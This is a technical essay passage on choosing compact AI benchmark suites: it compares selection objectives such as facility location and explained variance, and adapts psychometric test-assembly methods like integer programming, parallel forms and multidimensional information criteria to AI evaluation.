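These values are somewhat inflated because R² here uses the older models' average as its baseline. Suppose scores are standardised on the older models, and the later models have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Predicting 2 for every later model would then give an R² of 0.94 without distinguishing between them.

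Facility location had an R² of 0.52 on MTEB and 0.37 on HELM Lite, measured against the later models' own average. On Epoch AI's data its R² was −0.96, and no method was above zero. A few benchmarks could therefore show that a new generation of models was much stronger without predicting how those models differed from one another. The ranking of the methods on Epoch's data also changed with the cutoff date, so those results do not favour any objective.

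Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested later models one at a time, using only models released earlier to fit their predictor. With five random scores from the new model, the median error for a typical model was 4.8 points, and with ten it was 2.6. But they counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For one model with 21 scores, revealing ten meant that the median error was the smallest error among the 11 real predictions. The five-score figure is less affected, so it is the better guide.

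### Selection under a cost budget

MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, so sets of five subjects can differ greatly in size. A limit of 140 questions, or 1% of MMLU, allows only one subject. Under that limit, the subject chosen by facility-location gain per question reached an R² of 0.836. The best single subject of any size reached 0.860, so a small subject was almost as good.

Taking subjects in the ordinary greedy order, which ignores their size, and skipping any that did not fit gave an R² of 0.373, much worse than the 0.707 for random choice. The subjects at the top of that order were too large to fit, which left one of the advanced mathematics subjects that are poor proxies for the rest.

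Running the smallest subjects first worked about as well as cost-aware facility location. It was significantly better at budgets of 2, 3 and 5%, by up to 0.006, and significantly worse at the other four budgets, by up to 0.008. A 5% budget allows seven subjects of 100 questions or one large subject. Since most MMLU subjects reflect the same two dimensions, seven small ones usually cover those dimensions well, and their peculiarities partly cancel. Smola also broke ties between subjects of equal size by explained variance, so the rule did not rely on size alone.

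Whether cheapest-first does better than facility location depends on what the evaluator counts toward the budget. Installing a benchmark and checking its output takes work regardless of its length. When Smola counted an extra 173 questions for each subject, equal to the median length, cheapest-first did worse than facility location at all but one of the budgets large enough to include any subject. The number of questions can also be a poor measure of running costs. On HELM Lite, the number of questions in a benchmark had a correlation of only 0.14 with the number of tokens it used.

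An evaluator could instead spread the same number of questions over all the benchmarks. On a matrix of 62 benchmarks with results for every question, whole benchmarks chosen by facility location gave better predictions than uniformly drawn questions at budgets of 800 or more questions. The comparison disadvantages random questions, because a uniform draw takes most of them from the largest benchmarks while R² counts every benchmark equally. Smola did not test questions chosen by item response theory.

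### How close greedy selection came to the optimum

For suites of three benchmarks, Smola could check every possible set and compare the greedy choice with the best one. On the four matrices tested, greedy selection for facility location averaged at least 98.8% of the best possible value, and it reached 96% in the worst trial. Greedy selection for explained variance has no fixed guarantee, but it averaged at least 97.7%.

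Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked all 53,130 ways to choose five of 25 cheap benchmarks. Their greedy set predicted scores with a median error of 4.55 points, compared with 4.47 for the best set. The two sets shared three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot. Different selections can be almost equally good, as in the old ETS tests.

For larger suites, a solver could find the best facility-location set. With xᵢ = 1 if the suite includes benchmark i, and yᵢⱼ = 1 if i serves as the proxy for j, the programme is

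maximise Σ rᵢⱼ yᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ yᵢⱼ = 1 for every benchmark j

yᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢ for every pair

and Σ xᵢ = k

For the 57 MMLU subjects, this formulation has 3,249 proxy variables. A cost budget would add one more linear constraint. Explained variance does not fit this form because it depends on the inverse of the selected benchmarks' correlation matrix. The results for three and five benchmarks suggest that an exact solution would improve the suite very little, so a solver would be useful mainly for adding other rules.

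### Measuring an ability and covering a suite

Educational tests that measure several abilities raise the same question of what to optimise, because item information is then a matrix. *Estimating and Using Block Information in the Thurstonian IRT Model* describes how test makers reduce this matrix to a single number before assembling a form. *Testlet-Based Multidimensional Adaptive Testing* lists several options, including two common ones: maximising the determinant of the information matrix, and minimising the trace of its inverse, which is the sum of the abilities' error variances. Entropy corresponds to the determinant criterion, and explained variance to the trace criterion.

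Suppose a test estimates two abilities with independent errors whose variances are 0.8 and 0.1. Halving either variance doubles the determinant of the information matrix, so a rule that maximizes the determinant treats the two improvements as equal. The trace of the covariance matrix is the sum of the variances. Halving the larger variance reduces it from 0.9 to 0.5, but halving the smaller one reduces it only to 0.85. Prediction error across a suite is also a sum of variances, so the trace matches it better than the determinant does.

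In tests of people, the choice of criterion often matters less. *Estimating and Using Block Information in the Thurstonian IRT Model* cites a simulation of adaptive questionnaires in which the determinant and the sum of variances were the two best criteria. The test maker has picked a few abilities in advance and wants to measure all of them, so any reduction in uncertainty about them is useful. Entropy calculated from benchmark scores isn't tied to such a list, and it rises with any variation peculiar to a benchmark, including noise.

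A test of one general ability would need yet another selection. The most informative benchmarks would be those that correlate most strongly with the rest, and several of them together would measure the ability very precisely if they were independent apart from it. One of Smola's baselines ranks benchmarks by their average correlation with all the others. With five MMLU subjects, it reached an R² of 0.875, below the 0.890 for random choice. The five subjects it chose had an average correlation of 0.98 with one another, compared with 0.71 for those chosen by facility location. Such a set can rank models by general ability, but it leaves out the mathematics subjects, whose scores partly depend on something else.

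### Capabilities that no benchmark measures

All these objectives depend on which benchmarks are in the score matrix. To test what happens when a new kind of benchmark arrives, Smola hid one type of MTEB task during selection. The selected benchmarks predicted the hidden tasks no better than random ones did (R² of 0.67 versus 0.68). R² rose to 0.71 when the hidden tasks were included as prediction targets but still could not be selected. Including them requires some earlier models' scores on those tasks, and no such scores exist for a capability that nobody has tested. A suite can therefore predict every existing benchmark well and still miss that capability.

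Before any model has been scored on a new benchmark, the text of its questions can give a first indication of whether it resembles existing ones. Yao and colleagues measured how much the questions of 35 benchmarks overlap in content and ordered the benchmarks by facility location. MMLU came first, and the similar MMLU-Pro came 25th. The researchers did not test how well this order predicts scores. Benchmarks with similar wording can also differ greatly in difficulty, and an easy one may no longer separate models that a harder one on the same topics still separates.

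Existing benchmarks may also be less redundant than they look. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a typical benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its closest neighbour, but some pairs shared only five models. Two unrelated benchmarks with five shared models have about a 7% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.85 in either direction, and each closest neighbour was chosen from up to 132 candidates. A suite of safety tests had the lowest correlation with its closest neighbour, at 0.62. Facility location would give such a suite little credit beyond its own score, so an evaluator who needs it has to require its inclusion.

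Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that a predictable score does not make a benchmark unnecessary. Running it can show which tasks a model fails and whether the model may have seen the questions in training. If developers know which five benchmarks an evaluator uses, they may raise those scores without improving the capabilities the other benchmarks measure. Smola suggests starting the selection from a set of mandatory benchmarks and occasionally running the full suite.

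## An AI evaluation suite written as an assembly problem

An evaluator can write other rules as constraints besides a mandatory benchmark. The programme below uses invented numbers to illustrate how several rules from the earlier sections combine in selecting a suite of agent tasks. The suite has to show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the ability level θ* at which its developer must add safeguards.

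Let xᵢ be 1 if the suite includes task i, and yₑ be 1 if it includes environment e, such as a simulated company network. Running task i costs cᵢ, and setting up environment e costs sₑ once. The programme is

maximise Σ Iᵢ(θ*) xᵢ

subject to the following constraints:

| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Compute budget | Σ cᵢxᵢ + Σ sₑyₑ ≤ budget |
| Quota for each domain d | minimum ≤ sum of x over the tasks in d ≤ maximum |
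| At most one of any near-duplicate pair | xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for each such pair |
| Tasks that share an environment enter together | xᵢ = yₑ for every task i in environment e |

The objective is a plain sum because only one ability level matters. An evaluator with several thresholds would instead maximise the information at whichever threshold has the least, as in the 40-question language test.

### Four tasks and a budget of 10

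| Task | Domain | Information at θ* | Cost | Information per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coding | 0.66 | 6 | 0.110 |
| B | coding | 0.50 | 5 | 0.100 |
| C | mathematics | 0.48 | 5 | 0.096 |
| D | coding, near-duplicate of B | 0.54 | 5 | 0.108 |

Greedy selection by information per cost takes A, which leaves 4 units, too few for any other task. The total is 0.66, and the suite has no mathematics.

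If the budget is the only rule, the best choice is B and D, with a total of 1.04. But this total counts nearly the same evidence twice. If the result on B adds nothing once the result on D is known, the two together are worth no more than D alone, which is worth 0.54.

If duplicates are barred and one mathematics task is required, the best suite is C and D, with a total of 1.02. Either rule alone would give the same suite. The solution to the relaxed problem includes all of C and five sixths of A, for a total of 1.03, which already shows that C and D are within 1% of the optimum. A greedy method that fills the mathematics place first also finds this suite, because A no longer fits once C is included, and the method then selects D over B.

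The example exaggerates how much information greedy selection loses when the tasks it picks don't fill the budget exactly. When the budget is the only constraint, the greedy total falls short of the best total by less than the information of the first task that does not fit. A standard error of 0.32 requires information of about 10, which would use about 100 units of budget with tasks like these. The loss would then be at most 0.66, or about 7%. Overlapping quotas can still cause larger losses in a suite of that size.

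No two of the four tasks share an environment. Suppose C could be selected only together with a fifth task that costs 3 and has information of 0.10. The pair would cost 8, no coding task would fit into the remaining 2 units, and the total information would drop from 1.02 to 0.58. An evaluator should therefore reserve this rule for tasks that make sense only together, such as the stages of one intrusion. For other tasks, xᵢ ≤ yₑ is enough. With this constraint, the set-up cost counts once and the solver can choose among the environment's tasks, much as van der Linden let it choose among the questions on a passage.

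Tasks in one environment may also depend on one another. If scores on five equally difficult Rasch tasks have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 among models of the same ability, their total score provides only as much information as 2.8 independent tasks. The programme should use this lower figure for the group, or it will overstate the information from large environments and select too many tasks from them.

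### What evaluators know and what they must estimate

| Input | Where it comes from | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environments | the task files | almost none |
| Domains and quotas | expert judgement | parts of the capability that nobody listed |
| Near-duplicates | comparison of texts and origins | how similar is too similar |
| Costs | runs of earlier models | a new model may use many more tokens |
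| Information at θ* | answers of earlier models | few models, perhaps none near θ* |

Experts have to set the quotas, because they cannot be derived from the score matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a "coding ability" benchmark that tests only the completion of Python functions and leaves out debugging, system design, documentation and code review. The chapter recommends that experts judge coverage by comparing the tasks with a definition of the capability, and notes that AI evaluators often skip this step. Writing the programme forces evaluators to do it. If the experts ask for five debugging tasks and the pool has two, the solver reports that no suite meets the quotas, and the evaluator knows which tasks to write.

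Quotas can also limit the influence of factors unrelated to the capability. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that many language models are more likely to choose answers in certain positions in a list, and that formatting can change their responses substantially. An evaluator could require the correct answer to appear equally often in each position, as ETS did in tests for people, and cap the share of tasks in any one format.

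Costs are uncertain because agents differ in how long they keep working on a task. A token limit per task sets a known maximum cost, but it may stop a capable agent before it finishes.

Information at the threshold is the hardest input to estimate, especially for a dangerous capability that no model has reached yet. Suppose all 12 calibration models are two units below θ*. Each has a 12% chance of solving a Rasch task whose difficulty equals θ*, so there is a 22% chance that none of them solves it. If none does, the data give no finite estimate of the task's difficulty, and the evaluator might discard one of the most useful tasks in the pool. Even if the models' abilities were known exactly, the standard error of the difficulty estimate would be about 0.9. Results from skilled people could help place such tasks on the scale, if the tasks are difficult for people and models for similar reasons.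 The solver is also more likely to select tasks whose information the calibration overestimates.

### A public and a private version

Parallel forms can give developers public tasks to inspect and evaluators private tasks that developers cannot train on. The programme works as it did for the two 30-item forms of 1991. Each task has two unknowns, pᵢ for inclusion in the public version and qᵢ for inclusion in the private one. Both versions have the same quotas and budget, and a limit on the difference in their information at θ* keeps them about equally precise.

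The rule against near-duplicates has to cover both versions at once:

pᵢ + qᵢ + pⱼ + qⱼ ≤ 1

Otherwise the solver could put B in the public version and D in the private one, and a developer who trained on B would have practised D. For the same reason, all the tasks from one environment must go into the same version. The four-task pool cannot supply two versions because it has only one mathematics task.

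Designers of tests for people often do the opposite and use close copies to make forms parallel. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* starts from 64 templates for visual puzzles, each with six clones. It uses integer programming to assemble three forms of 12 puzzles and two of 24, maximizing information while keeping differences between the forms small. Such clones would keep a public and a private AI suite equally difficult, but the public suite would show developers the private suite's templates.

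An evaluator may want several private versions of a suite so that a new one is ready if the first leaks. Assembling one public and five private versions at once from 1,000 tasks takes 6,000 task unknowns, one for each task in each version. *Simultaneous assembly of multiple test forms* describes a shortcut that needs only 2,000 at each step. The solver assembles one real version together with a dummy version, which stands for all the versions still to come and keeps the current one from using up the best tasks. The solver then returns the dummy's tasks to the pool and assembles the next version.

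If a model does much better on the public version than on the private one, its developer may have trained on the public tasks. With information of 10 in each version, the standard error of the difference between the two ability estimates is 0.45, so a gap below about 0.9 could be due to chance. For a model that solves half the private Rasch tasks, a gap of 0.9 means solving 71% of the public ones. Two short suites can therefore detect only severe overfitting in a single model.

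Publishing private scores gradually reveals information about the private tasks, even if nobody sees them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* describes a way to slow this down that suits a pair of versions. The evaluator adds random noise to the private score and publishes the result only if it is not close to the public score. Otherwise, the evaluator publishes only the public score. With the settings in the chapter's example, a developer who has not overfitted sees the noisy private score about 5% of the time, and so learns about the private set roughly 20 times more slowly. In the chapter, the evaluator draws the private tasks at random in each round. Parallel versions would reduce the false alarms that occur when one set happens to be harder.

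Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes the capability an evaluator wants to measure, the distribution of tasks that represents it, and the particular set drawn from that distribution. A strictly parallel public version reveals the distribution even if the private set stays hidden, so developers can train for its mix of topics and formats. The chapter recommends keeping the distribution private and publishing a definition of the capability and some proxies, which are tasks from other distributions that measure the same capability.

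An evaluator could follow this advice by giving the public version different quotas. A gap between the public and private scores would then be harder to interpret, since a model might be better at the public mix of tasks for legitimate reasons. As a compromise, the evaluator could release a small, strictly parallel sample alongside a larger proxy, though the sample would still reveal something about the private distribution.

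### Information about several abilities

The programme so far assumes one ability. If a suite measures coding and mathematics separately, the information in a task becomes a matrix. With discriminations a₁ for coding and a₂ for mathematics, its entries are

a₁²P(1 − P) and a₂²P(1 − P) on the diagonal, and a₁a₂P(1 − P) in the two other places

The information matrices of independent tasks still add up, but the error variances of the two ability estimates are the diagonal entries of the inverse of their sum, and matrix inversion is not linear. Minimising the error variances or maximising the determinant of the sum is therefore no longer a linear objective.

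The trace of the information matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so it ignores the entries off the diagonal. It is attractive as an objective because it is linear. Suppose the suite has room for two tasks and models have a 50% chance of solving each one. A mixed task needs coding and mathematics equally and has a₁ = a₂ = 2, so every entry of its information matrix is 1. A pure task needs only one of the two abilities and gives information of 0.5 about it.

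| Suite | Trace | Determinant | Error variance, coding | Error variance, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixed tasks | 4 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| One mixed, one pure coding | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| One pure coding, one pure mathematics | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |

Each criterion selects a different suite. The trace is highest for the two mixed tasks, which measure the sum of the abilities precisely but cannot distinguish a model that is strong at coding and weak at mathematics from one with the opposite profile. The determinant is highest for the second suite, and the sum of the error variances is lowest for the third.

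If every task measures only one ability, separate information targets avoid the problem because they are linear constraints. But many agent tasks require several abilities, and the data may not show which ones. Stanford AIMS Lab gives an example where two correlated abilities produce the same correlations between items as one general ability plus two specific ones. The two descriptions give different information matrices and possibly different suites, so the evaluator has to decide which abilities to report on before choosing an objective.

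### Linear approximations and exact solutions

*Multidimensional constrained test assembly* describes two mathematical programming approaches to the problem, one for the error variances and one for the determinant. Both gave good results on a mathematics item pool that measures two abilities. It is doubtful whether these linear approximations extend to more than two abilities.

Debeer, van Rijn and Ali (2020), in *Multidimensional Test Assembly Using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, looked for targets that a solver can use to assemble parallel forms measuring several abilities. They derived some from the information matrix and others from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well a set of answers distinguishes two ability profiles. The divergence is a single number for any number of abilities, and it adds up over independent items. Debeer and colleagues compared the targets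 on simulated pools and a pool based on real items, and reported promising results for the divergence.

The tasks in the table show why it can help. A model that is one unit above average in coding and one below in mathematics and a model with the opposite profile both have a 50% chance on a mixed task, so its divergence is 0. On a pure coding task their chances are 80% and 20%, and the divergence is 0.86. A programme that maximises the divergence between these two profiles would avoid the mixed tasks that maximising the trace would select. But the evaluator has to choose which profiles the suite should distinguish.

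Work on the design of experiments offers exact solutions to a closely related problem, in which the items are possible measurements and the abilities are the unknown coefficients of a regression. *Mixed-integer linear programming for computing optimal experimental designs* (2023) shows that a linear programme with whole-number unknowns can minimise the sum of the error variances. The covariance matrix V becomes a set of continuous unknowns, tied to the selection by the condition that the information matrix times V is the identity matrix. This condition contains products of a 0-1 unknown x and an entry v of V. If v must lie between known limits L and U, a new variable w can replace each product:

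Lx ≤ w ≤ Ux

v − U(1 − x) ≤ w ≤ v − L(1 − x)

The first line makes w equal to 0 when x is 0, and the second makes it equal to v when x is 1. The replacement is therefore exact, but it needs limits that the best design is sure to satisfy. For the determinant, *Computing exact D-optimal designs by mixed integer second order cone programming* (Sagnol and Harman, 2014) gives an exact formulation that a more general type of solver can handle, together with any linear constraints.

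The same formulations could work for a suite with one ability profile of interest, but they grow quickly as abilities and profiles are added. With two abilities and one profile, V has three distinct entries, so 1,000 tasks need 3,000 extra variables. With five abilities and three levels of each, V has 15 distinct entries at each of 243 profiles, so the same 1,000 tasks need about 3.6 million extra variables.

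### Greedy and genetic methods against the trace

Most comparisons of these objectives come from forced-choice questionnaires, in which people see statements about different personality traits in blocks of two or more and rank the statements within each block. A choice between two positively worded statements measures the difference between two traits, so each block provides information about more than one trait.

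In simulations published in 2023, blocks of two, three or four statements measured five traits, and each method selected a quarter of the blocks from a pool. An integer programme maximised the trace of the information matrix relative to a target. One greedy rule added the block that most reduced the error variances, and another added the block that most increased the matrix's determinant. The greedy rules performed better overall because their better objectives made up for a weaker search.

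The advantage was small, however. The average error in the trait estimates was about 0.29 for all three methods and 0.34 for random blocks. The simulations also tested how well a questionnaire identified people above a cutoff on each trait. When the statements within a block were similarly easy to agree with, the greedy rules found 70% of these people, the trace 68% and random blocks 66%. When the statements differed in this, the trace did as well as the greedy rules. The only constraint in the simulations was length, which is the easiest case for greedy selection. The difference can be larger in adaptive questionnaires. *On bank assembly and block selection in multidimensional forced-choice adaptive assessments* found that when blocks were put together during the test, the trace gave the worst results and a rule that minimises the error variances gave the best.

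A genetic algorithm published in 2026 searches more thoroughly than a greedy rule. It extends the method of *A genetic algorithm for optimal assembly of pairwise forced-choice questionnaires* to blocks of any size:

1. Create 50 random forms that satisfy the constraints.
2. For each form, copy part of it into a new form and fill the rest with random blocks, favouring those that appeared often among the 50.
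3. Keep the best 50 of the old and new forms, and return to step 2 until all 50 are identical.

The genetic algorithm maximises the average reliability of the trait estimates, which rises as their error variances fall, while the integer programme again maximises the trace. The comparison used 91 statements from an OECD survey of social and emotional skills. For a questionnaire of single statements, each measuring one trait, the two methods reached the same reliability. For 30 pairs of statements, the genetic algorithm's reliability was 0.08 higher, and the integer programme was hardly different from random selection. For 20 blocks of three, the genetic algorithm's reliability was only 0.01 higher, and it took more than 22 hours, compared with 7.7 seconds for the integer programme.

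A simulation with new pools showed what went wrong. Half the statements were negatively worded, such as "I avoid company" instead of "I enjoy company". Blocks that mix positively and negatively worded statements measure sums of traits rather than differences, so they complement the other blocks. The table shows the share of mixed blocks in the selected forms.

| | Genetic algorithm | Integer programme | Random |
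|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 60% | 8% | 50% |
| Blocks of three | 83% | 15% | 72% |

The trace does not reflect this complementarity, and the integer programme's forms were less reliable than random ones. But when the researchers added a quota for each combination of positive and negative statements, the integer programme did as well as the genetic algorithm. With 90 statements, the integer programme took 18 seconds for a form of pairs and 27 minutes for a form of blocks of three, while the genetic algorithm took 290 seconds and more than 27 hours.

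An AI evaluator could use the same remedy. In the example with coding and mathematics, if the rules required one pure task for each ability, even selecting by the trace would give the suite with the smallest error variances. A solver also handles many rules better than the genetic algorithm, which fills each form one block at a time without looking ahead and often gets stuck when the constraints are tight and the pool is small. The evaluator can then calculate the error variances of the solver's suite and check whether swapping any single task within the rules lowers them, as ETS did.
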